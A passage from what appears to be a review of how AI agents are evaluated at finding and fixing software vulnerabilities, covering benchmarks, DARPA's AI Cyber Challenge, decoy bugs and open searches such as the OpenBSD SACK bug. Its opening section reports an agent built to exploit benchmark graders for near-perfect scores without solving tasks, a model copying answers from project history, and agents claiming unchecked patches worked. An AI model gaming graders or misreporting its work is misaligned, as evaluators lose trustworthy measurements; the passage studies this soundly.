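An agent can also score well by exploiting the way a benchmark is graded. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, an agent that inspects a benchmark for such weaknesses and then exploits them to try to get the highest possible score. They ran it on ten popular agent benchmarks, mostly in programming and in operating computers or websites. BenchJack found 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks.

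The most serious flaws often arose because the grading software ran in the same environment as the agent or accepted results that the agent could alter. In other cases, the agent could access the answers. The researchers then had a second agent repair the benchmarks while BenchJack looked for new weaknesses. On four benchmarks with a sounder design, fewer than 10 percent of the tasks remained vulnerable after three rounds. Other benchmarks remained vulnerable because fixing them would have required a redesign.

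The audit shows what an agent could do but doesn't measure how often agents have inflated published scores this way. In one case, the developers of a coding model called IQuest-Coder-V1 reported a score of 81.4 percent on a programming benchmark, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from fixes in the project's recorded history.

CyberGym was not among the ten. Its design avoids the most common flaw, because the agent submits an input file and a separate server runs it. CyberGym-E2E puts the agent inside the build environment, which is more realistic but riskier, so Shi and colleagues prevented the agent from changing the tests and build files. They also told it not to look anything up on the internet. They still saw agents claim that a patch worked without having checked it. Vals AI went further and reran its whole benchmark on machines without an internet connection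 and with a more secure grader. It warns against comparing the new scores with the old ones.

### Only bugs that a fuzzer could find

The source of a benchmark's bugs limits what it can test, even with perfect grading and no contamination. OSS-Fuzz found every bug in CyberGym, so each one was in code that an existing harness reached, could be triggered by a single input file, and caused an error that a sanitizer recognized. Nearly all the projects are in C or C++. Three kinds of error make up 60 percent of the tasks: reading past the end of a block of memory, using memory that the program never filled, and reading from an invalid address.

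The researchers included a bug found by OSS-Fuzz only if developers had fixed it in a change that could be isolated and had explained that change in a note. For CyberGym-E2E, the old project also had to build in a modern environment and have good tests. About half of the candidates failed to build.

Wang and colleagues present the bugs as hard for fuzzers to find and cite the median of 324 days from Keller and colleagues' study. For many bugs, however, that figure includes time before fuzzing began.

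An invented example shows how this selection can mislead. Suppose a library has 100 bugs, of which fuzzing can find 60. Agent A finds 48 of these 60 and 4 of the other 40. Agent B finds 30 of the 60 and 24 of the other 40. On a benchmark made from the 60, A scores 80 percent and B scores 50 percent, but B finds more bugs in total (54 to 52). A project that already uses OSS-Fuzz would gain far more from B, because B finds six times as many of the bugs that fuzzing misses.

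Actual agents may not differ in this way. Skill at reading code probably helps with both kinds of bug, and the open search found some that OSS-Fuzz had missed. But the benchmark cannot measure the difference, because it has no bugs of the second kind, such as missing permission checks, faulty logins and bugs in functions without a harness. Reading code should have its greatest advantage over fuzzing on these bugs.

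For the same reason, a CyberGym score cannot show that an agent is better than continuous fuzzing. OSS-Fuzz would score 100 percent because the benchmark is made of bugs it found, though with far more computing time than any agent got.

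## Tests with planted bugs

A benchmark made of bugs that OSS-Fuzz found leaves out the bugs that OSS-Fuzz missed. Evaluators can get a complete list by planting the bugs themselves. If an evaluator adds ten bugs to a library and an agent finds seven, the agent's recall on those bugs is 70 percent, and the evaluator knows which three it missed.

Newly planted bugs also have no published fix that a model could have memorized. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to repair public C and C++ bugs and found that an average of 25 percent of their patches closely resembled the developers' own. Some of this resemblance may not come from memorization, because a missing bounds check can be written in only a few ways. However, planted bugs may differ from those that programmers make by accident.

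### LAVA and FixReverter

LAVA, which Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues published in 2016, inserts memory errors automatically. It runs a program on a sample input and looks for bytes of the input that are still in memory but no longer affect what the program does. At a later point in the program's execution, it adds code that corrupts a memory access if those bytes hold a particular value. In the note parser, LAVA might pick four letters of the note's text, which the parser copies but never examines. The added code would send the copy to the wrong address whenever those letters spelled a certain word. LAVA can also produce an input that triggers each bug, so the evaluator knows the bug is real.

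Few programmers accidentally write code that fails when the input contains a specific four-byte value. The design also favors fuzzers that copy compared values into their inputs, because they find the right four bytes almost immediately. A fuzzer may score high on such bugs mainly because it has this feature.

FixReverter, a tool from 2022, plants bugs by reversing the way developers fix them. Many fixes add a check, such as one that rejects a note if n is above 16. FixReverter searches a program for checks of this form and disables those whose absence looks dangerous. The planted bugs are more realistic because they resemble the mistake of a programmer who forgot the check. However, another part of the program may catch the same bad values, in which case no input can trigger the bug, so the evaluator is less certain that every bug on the list is real.

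To build PatchBench, Shen and colleagues moved old bugs into newer versions of the same projects and altered the code around them. Its 213 tasks test only how well systems repair bugs. The largest test of bug finding used bugs that people had planted by hand.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA held the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final in August 2025, where their systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on model fees. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account, the systems had no internet access beyond approved models and whatever they needed to build their software.

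The fullest account of the final is *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)*, by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who include organizers and members of three finalist teams. The winner, Team Atlanta, helped fund the work. The organizers made 48 scored challenges from 24 projects in OSS-Fuzz, some of which they had enrolled for the purpose. The challenges contained 63 bugs, 40 in C and 23 in Java. The organizers wrote most of the bugs by hand, modeling them on past vulnerabilities, but a few were natural bugs found during the preparations.

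In 16 challenges, a system had to search a whole project, as a developer might before a release. In the other 32, it received a change to the code and had to find any bug that the change introduced. The changes with planted bugs were only 163 to 1,407 lines long, which greatly narrowed the search. Slightly fewer than half of the bugs were in these challenges.

An input that triggered a bug earned up to 2 points, and a working patch up to 6. A team could earn up to 7 more by correctly grouping its findings about one bug, or lose as many by grouping them wrongly. Points for inputs and patches fell by as much as half as time ran out. Wrong submissions reduced a team's total for that challenge, but only mildly. A system that was right half the time lost 6 percent, and one that was right 40 percent of the time lost 13 percent. Both figures fit the formula

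penalty = (1 − a)⁴,

where a is the share of correct submissions. By this formula, a system that was wrong four times out of five would still keep 59 percent of its points.

Finding bugs contributed only a small part of most teams' scores.

| Team | Final score | Points for triggering bugs | Share of triggering inputs that were valid | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 100% | $103,300 |
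| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 90.3% | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 61.8% | $31,800 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 80.0% | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 90.3% | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 91.1% | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 100% | $7,800 |

The final ranking is a poor measure of which system was best at finding bugs. The team 42-b3yond-6ug came second at triggering bugs but sixth overall, because a software fault made it lose most of its points for patches. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped making progress partway through, and the most likely cause is a Wireshark challenge whose compiled files took up about a terabyte of disk space.

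### What the models added to fuzzing

All seven teams ran several fuzzers in parallel. Six also had a language model write seeds, usually as a script that generates them. Five had an agent construct inputs aimed at particular flaws and passed its failed attempts to their fuzzers. For the note parser, an agent might write a valid file but set n to 5, which is too low to cause the overrun. A fuzzer that starts from this file only has to change the fifth byte. Three teams also told the agent which code the fuzzers had reached.

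Zhang, Park and colleagues later ran ordinary parallel fuzzing on the same bugs. Each harness that could expose a bug got 16 processor cores for up to six hours, and they combined the results of three runs. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 bugs. It found 30 of the 40 C bugs but only 4 of the 23 Java bugs. Many Java programs expect highly structured input, and several of the planted Java bugs made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

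The teams found 22 bugs that this fuzzing missed, 15 of them in code changes. Some of these bugs required compressed or specially encoded input, which a model can produce after reading the code that decodes it. Zhang, Park and colleagues credit the models with most of the advantage, since few teams had improved their fuzzers in other ways. They did not run the systems without the models to test this.

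In C, plain fuzzing found 30 of the 40 planted bugs, while the winner, Team Atlanta, found 29 by the count of Sheng and colleagues. The fuzzer's task was easier, because the researchers told it which harnesses to run and it did not have to manage dozens of challenges at once. Even so, the comparison suggests that the planted C bugs were much easier to find than bugs that have survived years of OSS-Fuzz.

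### Bugs found and the cost of each

The seven teams together found 54 of the planted bugs and patched 43. The published percentages differ because sources give different totals for the planted bugs. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* and a DARPA podcast both give 70, so the teams found 77 percent and patched 61 percent. The review gives 63, which fits the 86 and 68 percent on DARPA's results page. Five further challenges had no harness and did not count towards the scores, which may explain the difference in totals.

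In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37 percent of the planted bugs and patched 25 percent. The semifinal used different bugs and only five projects, so the rise from 37 to 86 percent found does not measure how much the systems improved.

*Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, from ARPA-H, the health research agency that supported the contest, gives an average cost of about $152 per task and compares this with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reported bugs. But that average covers every kind of successful submission, including inputs, patches, verdicts on other people's reports and groups of findings. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which implies about 2,360 successes. The review counts only 590 submissions, right or wrong, after removing duplicates. The average therefore seems to include repeated inputs for the same bug. Lacrosse alone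 submitted more than 1,200 of these.

A bounty normally pays for one new bug. Total spending averaged about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted bugs, which overstates the cost for a single system because seven teams were doing the same work. Team Atlanta spent about $2,400 for each of its 43 unique, valid triggering inputs, and that money also paid for its patches.

### Were the planted bugs realistic?

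Some of the planted bugs were clearly unrealistic. At least three were backdoors that contained the word "flag", as in hacking contests, and a system could repair them by deleting the marked code. Others were unusually close together. One function in the network tool shadowsocks had five overflows that differed only by line number, and several teams' software merged them into one bug. One harness for PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, had six bugs that caused hangs or exhausted memory. A fuzzer that hit an easy one kept hitting it and could not reach the others.

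The organizers made some bugs easy on purpose. They wrote in their notes on Wireshark, shadowsocks and systemd that those challenges were meant to test patching and deduplication. The easy bugs explain part of fuzzing's success in C. The share of bugs found therefore depends partly on what the organizers wanted to test.

The best evidence for testing with planted bugs is that the same systems also found natural ones. Zhang, Park and colleagues count 25 in ten projects, with at least one from every team, and 12 of them received a patch. The contest therefore did not merely select systems that recognize artificial flaws. But in the earlier count by ARPA-H, 12 of 18 natural bugs were in Java code, whereas nearly two thirds of the planted ones were in C. If natural bugs in C are rarer because fuzzers have already removed the easy ones, a test full of easy C bugs gives systems too much credit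 for finding bugs that fuzzers can already find.

### FuzzingBrain V2 on the C bugs

Sheng and colleagues tested FuzzingBrain V2 on the same 40 C bugs, and it found 36. They allowed $150 and two hours per bug for a code change, or $400 and four hours for a whole project. Plain fuzzing, given the same hint about which harness to use, found 30 bugs, which would have placed it second in their comparison.

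The system divides the work among several agents. One splits the project into features, such as the part that reads a certain block of an image file. A second goes through the functions and notes suspicious places, and a third checks these. A fourth writes scripts that generate inputs to trigger the suspected flaws. After several failures, it can see which functions an input reached. One fuzzer runs in the background throughout, while another mutates the failed inputs for each suspected flaw.

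Sheng and colleagues removed one part at a time.

| Version | Bugs found, of 40 | Average time per find in whole projects |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 36 | 18 minutes |
| No background fuzzer | 35 | 31 minutes |
| No checking agent | 30 | Most searches ran out of time |
| No division into features | 29 | 48 minutes |
| No view of what an input executed | 28 | 27 minutes |
| No fuzzer for suspected flaws | 19 | 2 minutes |

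The difference between 36 and 35 could easily be due to chance, but the larger drops are more convincing. Sheng and colleagues had classed 12 of the bugs as hard. The complete system found nine of these, while the version whose agents could not see which code their inputs executed found only one.

That feedback helped the agent trigger one hard bug. A program looked up the seconds of a timestamp in a table with entries numbered 0 to 59. A leap second has the number 60, so it makes the program read past the end of the table. But a check before the lookup let only certain historical leap seconds through. After seeing that its inputs never reached the lookup, the agent tried one historical leap second after another until the program failed.

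The agents noted 1,030 suspicious places, not counting duplicates, and the checking agent kept 96. Sheng and colleagues put this agent's recall at 97.2 percent because it kept 35 of the 36 bugs that the system found. The figure leaves out the other four of the 40 bugs, which the system missed.

FuzzingBrain V2 also found two bugs in curl that neither the finalists nor plain fuzzing had found. Both involved encrypted or otherwise transformed data, and the two searches cost $111 and $130. FuzzingBrain V2 used newer models than were available at the final, so its design may not fully explain these results.

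### Bugs that cause no crash

The contest's Java bugs included some that let an attacker read forbidden files or run commands, but each still had to trigger a sanitizer or make the program fail. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range. Its 250 tasks, in eight programming languages, use new vulnerabilities that the researchers planted in real open-source projects. The tasks span 185 types of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list of the ways software can be insecure. The researchers group these types into ten classes. The agent receives the code and a description of who might attack the system, but no hint about what is wrong, where it is or how many places need repair.

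To score bugs that cause no crash, the researchers wrote attacks for each task and check whether these still work after the agent has changed the code. Suppose a file server should share one folder, but a planted flaw lets users request files outside it. The server doesn't fail when it hands over such a file. The test therefore requests a forbidden file and requires the server to refuse, then runs the project's ordinary tests to make sure that permitted downloads still work. The score is

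R = S × F,

where S is 1 if the repair blocks every attack and F is 1 if the ordinary functions still work. Otherwise each is 0. An agent that disables all downloads scores 0, and so does one that repairs only one of two faulty functions.

CWE-bench gives no credit for finding a bug without fixing it. A score of 0 may mean that the agent missed the flaw, or that it found the flaw but repaired it badly. False alarms don't lower the score unless the agent's unnecessary changes break a test. The benchmark therefore measures whether an agent can make code safe, but not its recall or precision in finding bugs.

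Claude Opus 5.5 did best, solving 67.1 percent of tasks on an average attempt and 79.2 percent at least once in four attempts. Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra were within three percentage points of its average, a gap that could be due to chance. The best model also varied by weakness class. Agents had the most trouble with weaknesses in how software handles logins and sessions and how it decides which requests to trust. These weaknesses usually don't cause a crash that a fuzzer could detect.

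Some of the successful repairs may still be wrong. When Zhang, Park and colleagues gave Claude Code the contest's bugs to patch, 53 of its patches passed every automatic check, but experts rejected 20 of them. To try to prevent this, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had people and AI judges look for incomplete repairs that their tests had accepted, then added more tests.

Future models may train on planted bugs whose answers are public, including those the AI Cyber Challenge is releasing. CWE-bench has published 100 tasks and kept 150 private. The eleven agents tested did about equally well on both sets, with an average gap of 2.7 points. If later models do much better on the public tasks but not the private ones, memorization will be a likely reason.

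### The cost of false leads

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, planted harmless decoys instead of bugs. They took 70 cases from 33 OSS-Fuzz projects and made a second version of each with five decoys. Five models, all running in Claude Code, searched both versions for up to three hours. The researchers counted only bugs that were already in the code and that an agent could trigger.

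Each decoy resembles a past vulnerability, with outside input flowing towards a dangerous operation, but the operation runs only under a condition that no input can meet. For example, the program might proceed only if the square of an input number leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 21. Anyone who knows that 21 is 3 × 7 can rule this out, because such a square would leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and squares only ever leave 0 or 1. An agent could also rule it out by trying all 21 possible remainders of the input. The real decoys replace 21 with the product of two large secret primes, and without the primes there is no known fast way to show that the condition is impossible.

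With decoys in the code, the models confirmed 38.7 to 60.4 percent fewer real bugs. They used 30.6 to 51.5 percent of their output tokens on the decoys, and the models that used more had a larger drop in confirmed bugs. Warning Qwen3.8-Flash that there might be decoys helped only partly. It still found 37.2 percent fewer bugs than in the original code with the same warning. The warning also made it find fewer bugs in the original code, probably because it dismissed some real flaws.

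The losses were large because checking a possible flaw takes far longer than identifying it. In 300 earlier searches by Qwen3.8-Flash, checking took 11.1 times as long. The model identified an average of 32 possible flaws per search, began to check 24 and gave up on 63 percent of those checks, so it completed only about nine.

Ordinary false leads would probably make agents miss fewer bugs than these decoys did, because the researchers designed the decoys to be nearly impossible to dismiss. When they used a simple impossible condition instead, the agents missed fewer bugs. Harmless code that did not look vulnerable had the smallest effect, although agents used more tokens on it than on the decoys with a simple condition. The measurements are approximate, since the researchers counted different crash signatures rather than bugs confirmed to be separate, and had a language model judge how the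 agents used their time.

Precision doesn't measure the effort spent on false leads, because an agent that reports only real bugs has perfect precision even if it spent half its budget on leads it never reported. The AI Cyber Challenge ran a small test of how teams handle false leads, sending them 13 warnings, of which 5 were false. The best team that judged all 13 got 10 right, while calling every warning real would have got 8 right.

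### What a complete list makes possible

Nine of the contest's 63 bugs were not found by any team. Because the organizers had a complete list of the bugs, researchers could study why the systems missed these nine and could recognize progress when FuzzingBrain V2 later found two of them. An open search would not have shown that the nine existed, and a benchmark of past finds would have left out any that no tool had ever found.

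The natural bugs were almost certainly harder to find than the planted ones, of which the teams found 86 percent. If both kinds had been equally hard to find, the teams' 25 natural bugs would also be 86 percent of the total, or about 29, leaving only four in all 24 projects. That is hard to believe when Wireshark alone has 4.9 million lines of code and OSS-Fuzz keeps finding bugs in projects years after they enrol. The 86 percent is useful for comparing systems that search for the same planted bugs, but it is weak evidence of the share of natural bugs that any of them would find.

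## Searches for unknown bugs in heavily tested software

The AI Cyber Challenge was built around planted bugs, and the 25 natural bugs found there were a by-product. An evaluator can also plant no bugs and have an agent search the current version of real software. This kind of search cannot measure recall, because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in that version. Its advantage is that each confirmed find is a bug the maintainers did not know about.

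### Why evaluators turned to live code

Anthropic made the main argument for open searches when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that the model had mostly saturated the existing benchmarks, meaning that its scores were too close to the maximum to measure further progress. On CyberGym, it crashed the program in some way in 97.1 percent of the tasks, according to figures Anthropic published in June. By September, Anthropic had dropped CyberGym from its report on a new model because of saturation.

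The other concern was that a model might have memorized past bugs. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in Linux, it sometimes referred to walkthroughs that other people had published. A benchmark of past bugs makes it hard to tell recall from skill. But the training data can't have described a bug that nobody knew about, so they concluded that "a model’s discovery of a zero-day must be genuine".

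They concentrated on memory errors in critical software, partly because sanitizers can confirm these errors. They also argued that repeated audits have removed almost all the trivial bugs from this software, so the remaining bugs are almost by definition hard to find. But easy bugs can survive in code that no harness calls, as in GStreamer.

A month later, some of the same researchers were more cautious about what an open search can measure. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) called such searches qualitative evaluations that were useful for showcasing a model's capabilities, but they wanted benchmarks that could measure those capabilities precisely. They were writing about exploits, but an open search for bugs has the same limitation.

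### What a model could still remember

A bug that a project's maintainers don't know about, or at least haven't fixed, can already be public. Suppose OSS-Fuzz triggers the overrun in the note parser in January and the maintainers do not respond. Under the 90-day rule, the report becomes public in April, along with the file that causes the crash, and may be in the training data of a model built later that year. If an agent using that model then finds the overrun in the latest version, the bug will look like a zero-day unless somebody checks the old reports.

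A model may also already know about a similar bug. Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* reports that Max Justicz, an entrepreneur with a hobbyist's interest in security, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a severe flaw that could let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu. Justicz had found another vulnerability in the same code years earlier. He pointed the model at that code, told it about the old bug and asked for others that were as bad or worse. The model found the new bug, which Justicz describes as extremely convoluted, in two hours, but he had already told it where to look and what sort of flaw to look for.

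Human researchers also look for variants of old bugs, and Carlini and colleagues count an "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs" among the strengths of language models. Finding a variant is still evidence of skill, but it is weaker evidence that the model could have found the bug without the earlier one as a guide, so a report of the search should include the prompt.

Other people may also find the same bug during the search. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes the search that found 948 bugs in the Linux kernel, each of which lets an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The search and the manual analysis took ten days. By the end, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), developers had patched 61 of the bugs in the main version of Linux, and people were reporting and discussing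 299 of them publicly. Some of those reports may have been OpenAI's own. If many came from others, other people could find nearly a third of the bugs with their own methods at the same time. That would not suggest memorization, but it would make the finds weaker evidence of one particular model's ability.

An evaluator could rule out memorization almost completely by counting only bugs in code written after the model's training ended. However, such code has not had years of fuzzing, so finding a bug in it does little to show what a model can find in heavily tested software.

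### Seven thousand entry points, one run each

Anthropic also regularly runs a more systematic test on its models. The test uses about 1,000 open-source repositories from OSS-Fuzz, with roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a harness passes input to the code. The model gets one run on each entry point. Anthropic grades the worst crash the model produced on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash at tier 1 to complete control over what the program does next at tier 5.

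In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported results for three models. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100, and tier 3 in one. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5. If Anthropic counted each case only at its highest tier, the older models each crashed just under 4 percent of the entry points and Mythos Preview almost 9 percent, a gap too large to be explained by chance across 7,000 runs.

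All three models had the same targets and one attempt at each, and the results include failures. Anthropic therefore could not improve a score by repeating a run until it succeeded or by leaving out projects where the model found nothing, both of which can make reports of individual finds misleading. Every target already had a harness, which partly answers the objection that AI systems find bugs only in code nobody has fuzzed, but most OSS-Fuzz harnesses have low coverage.

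Like CyberGym's open search, the test has no fuzzer baseline. Anthropic did not publish the cost or length of its runs with these results, so outsiders cannot work out how much fuzzing the same money would have bought or how many crashes that fuzzing would have produced.

The 595 crashes could also come from far fewer bugs, because the repositories have an average of seven entry points each and several entry points can reach the same bug. This affects all three models, so it matters less for comparing them than for the totals.

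### Later results on a different set of targets

Anthropic has since changed the test. For Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic used only about 830 entry points, from 228 projects, for which it already had inputs that caused a crash. The model still received no clues about the bugs. In September, Anthropic reported results for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on a set of the same size.

| Model | Entry points crashed | Complete takeovers |
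|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 12 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |

Mythos Preview's score rose from almost 9 percent in April to 76.7 percent in June because the targets were different. Readers therefore need to know how Anthropic chose the targets to interpret a percentage from this test. Selecting entry points with known crashes makes each failure a real miss, which brings the score closer to recall. But the set can then be biased by how those crashes were found, which is also a weakness of benchmarks. If they came from earlier runs of Claude, for example, the set favors bugs that Claude models can find.

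Only the table's crash column is relevant to how well a model finds bugs. With 830 targets, two equally good models could easily differ by nearly 4 points by chance. The last four models differ by less than that, so within five months of the April results the test could no longer distinguish Anthropic's best models at finding bugs. It can still distinguish them at exploiting bugs, since Opus 5 crashed as many targets as Mythos 5 but took complete control in 4 cases rather than 13. This agrees with Anthropic's July assessment that Opus 5 had improved at identifying vulnerabilities but was well behind at exploiting them.

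Anthropic designed, ran and graded the test. The closest thing to outside evidence about the same models comes from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla has no reason to fix bugs that aren't real. But the two searches covered different versions of the browser and may not have had equal budgets. In Anthropic's own test, with one run per target, Mythos Preview caused only a little over twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6, so some of the larger gap in Firefox may come from a more thorough search.

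### The OpenBSD search

OpenBSD is an operating system with a reputation for security, and many firewalls and routers use it. Carlini and colleagues searched it for unknown bugs by giving each agent the source code in a container with no internet connection. A short prompt amounted to asking the agent to find a security vulnerability. The agent could read the code, run it, add debugging output and check whether suspected bugs were real. It then reported either that there was no bug or that it had found one, with an input to demonstrate it.

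Each agent got a different file to concentrate on, because many agents with the same prompt would probably have kept finding the same bug. The model had first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet or handles logins would get a 5. The agents started with the highest-rated files and worked down. Finally, another agent read the reports and filtered out bugs that were real but would affect almost nobody.

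The search took about 1,000 runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responds to TCP connections, which carry most internet traffic. The developer who added the affected code to OpenBSD in November 1998 confirms in an article for APNIC (2026), the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, that the code contained the bug from the start.

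TCP numbers the bytes it sends, and the receiver acknowledges the ones that arrive. An extension called SACK lets the receiver acknowledge separate ranges, so the sender has to resend only what is missing. The sender keeps a list of "holes", the ranges the receiver has not yet acknowledged. If the receiver has acknowledged bytes 1, 2 and 5, the list contains one hole, bytes 3 and 4. When OpenBSD receives a new acknowledgement, it deletes any holes that the new range fills. If the range starts beyond the highest byte acknowledged so far, it also adds a hole to the end of the list.

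The code fails if one range both deletes the only hole in the list and adds a new one. OpenBSD deletes the hole, tries to attach the new one to it, and writes to an invalid address. It seems impossible for one range to do both, because it would have to start at or before byte 3 to delete the hole and after byte 5 to add a new one.

TCP's numbers have only 32 bits, however, and return to zero after about 4.3 billion. To decide which of two numbers comes first, OpenBSD subtracted one from the other and checked whether the result was negative. A smaller version with 4-bit numbers shows how this can go wrong. These run from 0 to 15, and in a subtraction the results 8 to 15 stand for −8 to −1. Take a range that starts at 12:

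12 − 3 = 9, which stands for −7, so 12 appears to come before 3.

5 − 12 = −7, so 5 appears to come before 12.

The range now seems to start both before the hole and after the last acknowledged byte. In normal traffic the numbers are never far enough apart for this to happen. But OpenBSD checked that the end of a range was plausible without checking the start, so an attacker could send a start about 2 billion away from the real data.

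To find the bug by reading the code, an agent has to notice a missing check that is usually harmless by itself, see what happens when the list becomes empty, and realize that the overflow makes an apparently impossible condition possible. A fuzzer would need a connection with exactly one hole and then one of the few starting values that satisfy both comparisons. The bug is therefore good evidence that Mythos Preview can reason about code. Carlini and colleagues rely on OpenBSD's reputation and give no record of fuzzing for the SACK code, so it is less clear how much testing the bug had survived.

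### What the successful run cost

The run that found the SACK bug cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A project looking for the bug would also have had to pay for the runs that missed it, for a total of as much as $20,000. That total includes the cost of the other findings. At $20,000, 40 findings would average $500 each, not counting the cost of having people check them.

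Many attempts can make a rare success likely. Suppose that each run has a 0.2 percent chance of finding a particular bug. The chance that at least one of 1,000 runs finds it is

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86, or 86 percent.

Finding the bug takes 500 runs on average, which costs $10,000 at $20 a run. A 95 percent chance of finding it requires about 1,500 runs, or $30,000. Comparisons with the cost of a fuzzer or a human auditor should use these figures.

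The same arithmetic makes it hard to rank models by whether they found a particular bug. A weaker model with a 0.02 percent chance per run would have an 18 percent chance of finding the bug in 1,000 runs and an 86 percent chance in 10,000. If its runs cost a tenth as much, it would be just as good for the money. A developer who reports that a new model found the bug and an old one did not should also state how many runs each model had.

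One success is also a poor basis for estimating the chance that a run will find the bug. If one run in 1,000 finds it, the true chance per run could plausibly be anything from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. The chance of finding the bug again by repeating all 1,000 runs could then be anywhere from 2.5 percent to more than 99 percent.

These calculations treat all runs alike, although the agents in the OpenBSD search concentrated on different files. If only five of the 1,000 runs concentrated on the file with the SACK code, and each had a one in three chance of finding the bug, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87 percent, almost the same as before. But a model that finds a bug in a third of its attempts on the right file is far more capable than one that needs hundreds of attempts on that file. Distinguishing the two requires knowing the number of runs on each file as well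 as the total.

### How much a search misses

When several models search the same code for unknown bugs, comparing their findings can give some indication of what each search missed. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes such a comparison by the security company Echo. Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 searched the same versions of three widely used open-source projects, with the same surrounding software and validation process. They produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues by removing repeats, false alarms, documented behavior and findings in code that an attacker could not reach. Only one of these issues appeared in all three models' findings, while 20 appeared in two models' findings and 100 in only one model's.

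If each model had found most of the existing bugs, their lists would have overlapped much more. The estimate that Böhme borrowed from ecology, f₁²/(2f₂), gives 100²/(2 × 20), or 250 further issues that none of the models found. With only three searches, the usual correction lowers this to about 170. Even that may be too high, because the 121 issues were only potential ones. Two models are unlikely to make the same false report, so any false reports that remained would mostly be among the 100 issues that only one model found, and would raise the estimate. The low overlap still suggests that a single search with a single model misses many bugs.

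Forescout, another security company, measured recall directly by including software with known bugs. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* describes the study, which Forescout published in November 2026. Forescout's system, built around Claude models, searched ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that connects devices such as medical equipment and industrial controllers to a network. Conventional scanners flagged suspicious patterns in the code, agents judged whether an attacker could reach each one, and the system then tried to trigger the flaw.

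The system produced 362 initial findings. Removing duplicates left 312, of which testing and review confirmed 99, or 32 percent. These included 33 of 82 already known vulnerabilities, a recall of 40 percent. The other 66 confirmed bugs were new. The system did best on memory errors in code that processes network traffic and less well on flaws in logic or design, such as predictable values that should have been random.

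The recall figure can be used to estimate how many bugs the search missed. If the system found unknown bugs at the same 40 percent rate as known ones, the 66 new bugs came from a total of about 164, and about 98 remain. The real number is probably higher, because people had already found the known bugs, which suggests that these were easier to find. Forescout also used records of its earlier investigations to write the 32 rules for the scanners, and seven of the ten stacks had been part of earlier research. If some of the rules came from the same bugs later used to test the system, the 40 percent is too high.

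The models cost between $1,200 and $2,300, or at most $35 for each new vulnerability. The automated analysis took about 10 hours, but validation took about 80 more. If an engineer did all the validation at $100 an hour, it would cost $8,000 and raise the price of each new vulnerability to about $156. Neither figure includes the cost of building the system. Forescout compared the 90 hours with about nine months of manual analysis in its earlier project. The comparison is not quite fair, because the later search could use what Forescout had learned from that project.

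### A share of one release

AISLE searched a single, heavily audited library, OpenSSL, and reports what share of the published vulnerabilities it found. AISLE states that its autonomous analyzer found all twelve vulnerabilities published in the release of January 27, 2026.

OpenSSL's records support most of this. Its list *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits AISLE researchers with all twelve vulnerabilities, though they share the credit for one, CVE-2025-11187, with an outside finder. OpenSSL rated one vulnerability high severity, one moderate and ten low. The credits name people rather than software, so they confirm that AISLE reported the bugs but don't show how much of the work its system did without help.

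The list also includes bugs that OSS-Fuzz would have been unlikely to catch. In one, a command for signing files ignored everything after the first 16 megabytes and reported success. In another, an encryption routine could leave the last few bytes of a message unencrypted. Neither bug breaks a memory rule, so an ordinary sanitizer would not stop the program. However, three of the twelve bugs came from the same mistake in different places, using a value without checking its type, so a person or model that had found one would know what to look for. Four others affected only version 3.3 and later, so the code had not been through decades of testing.

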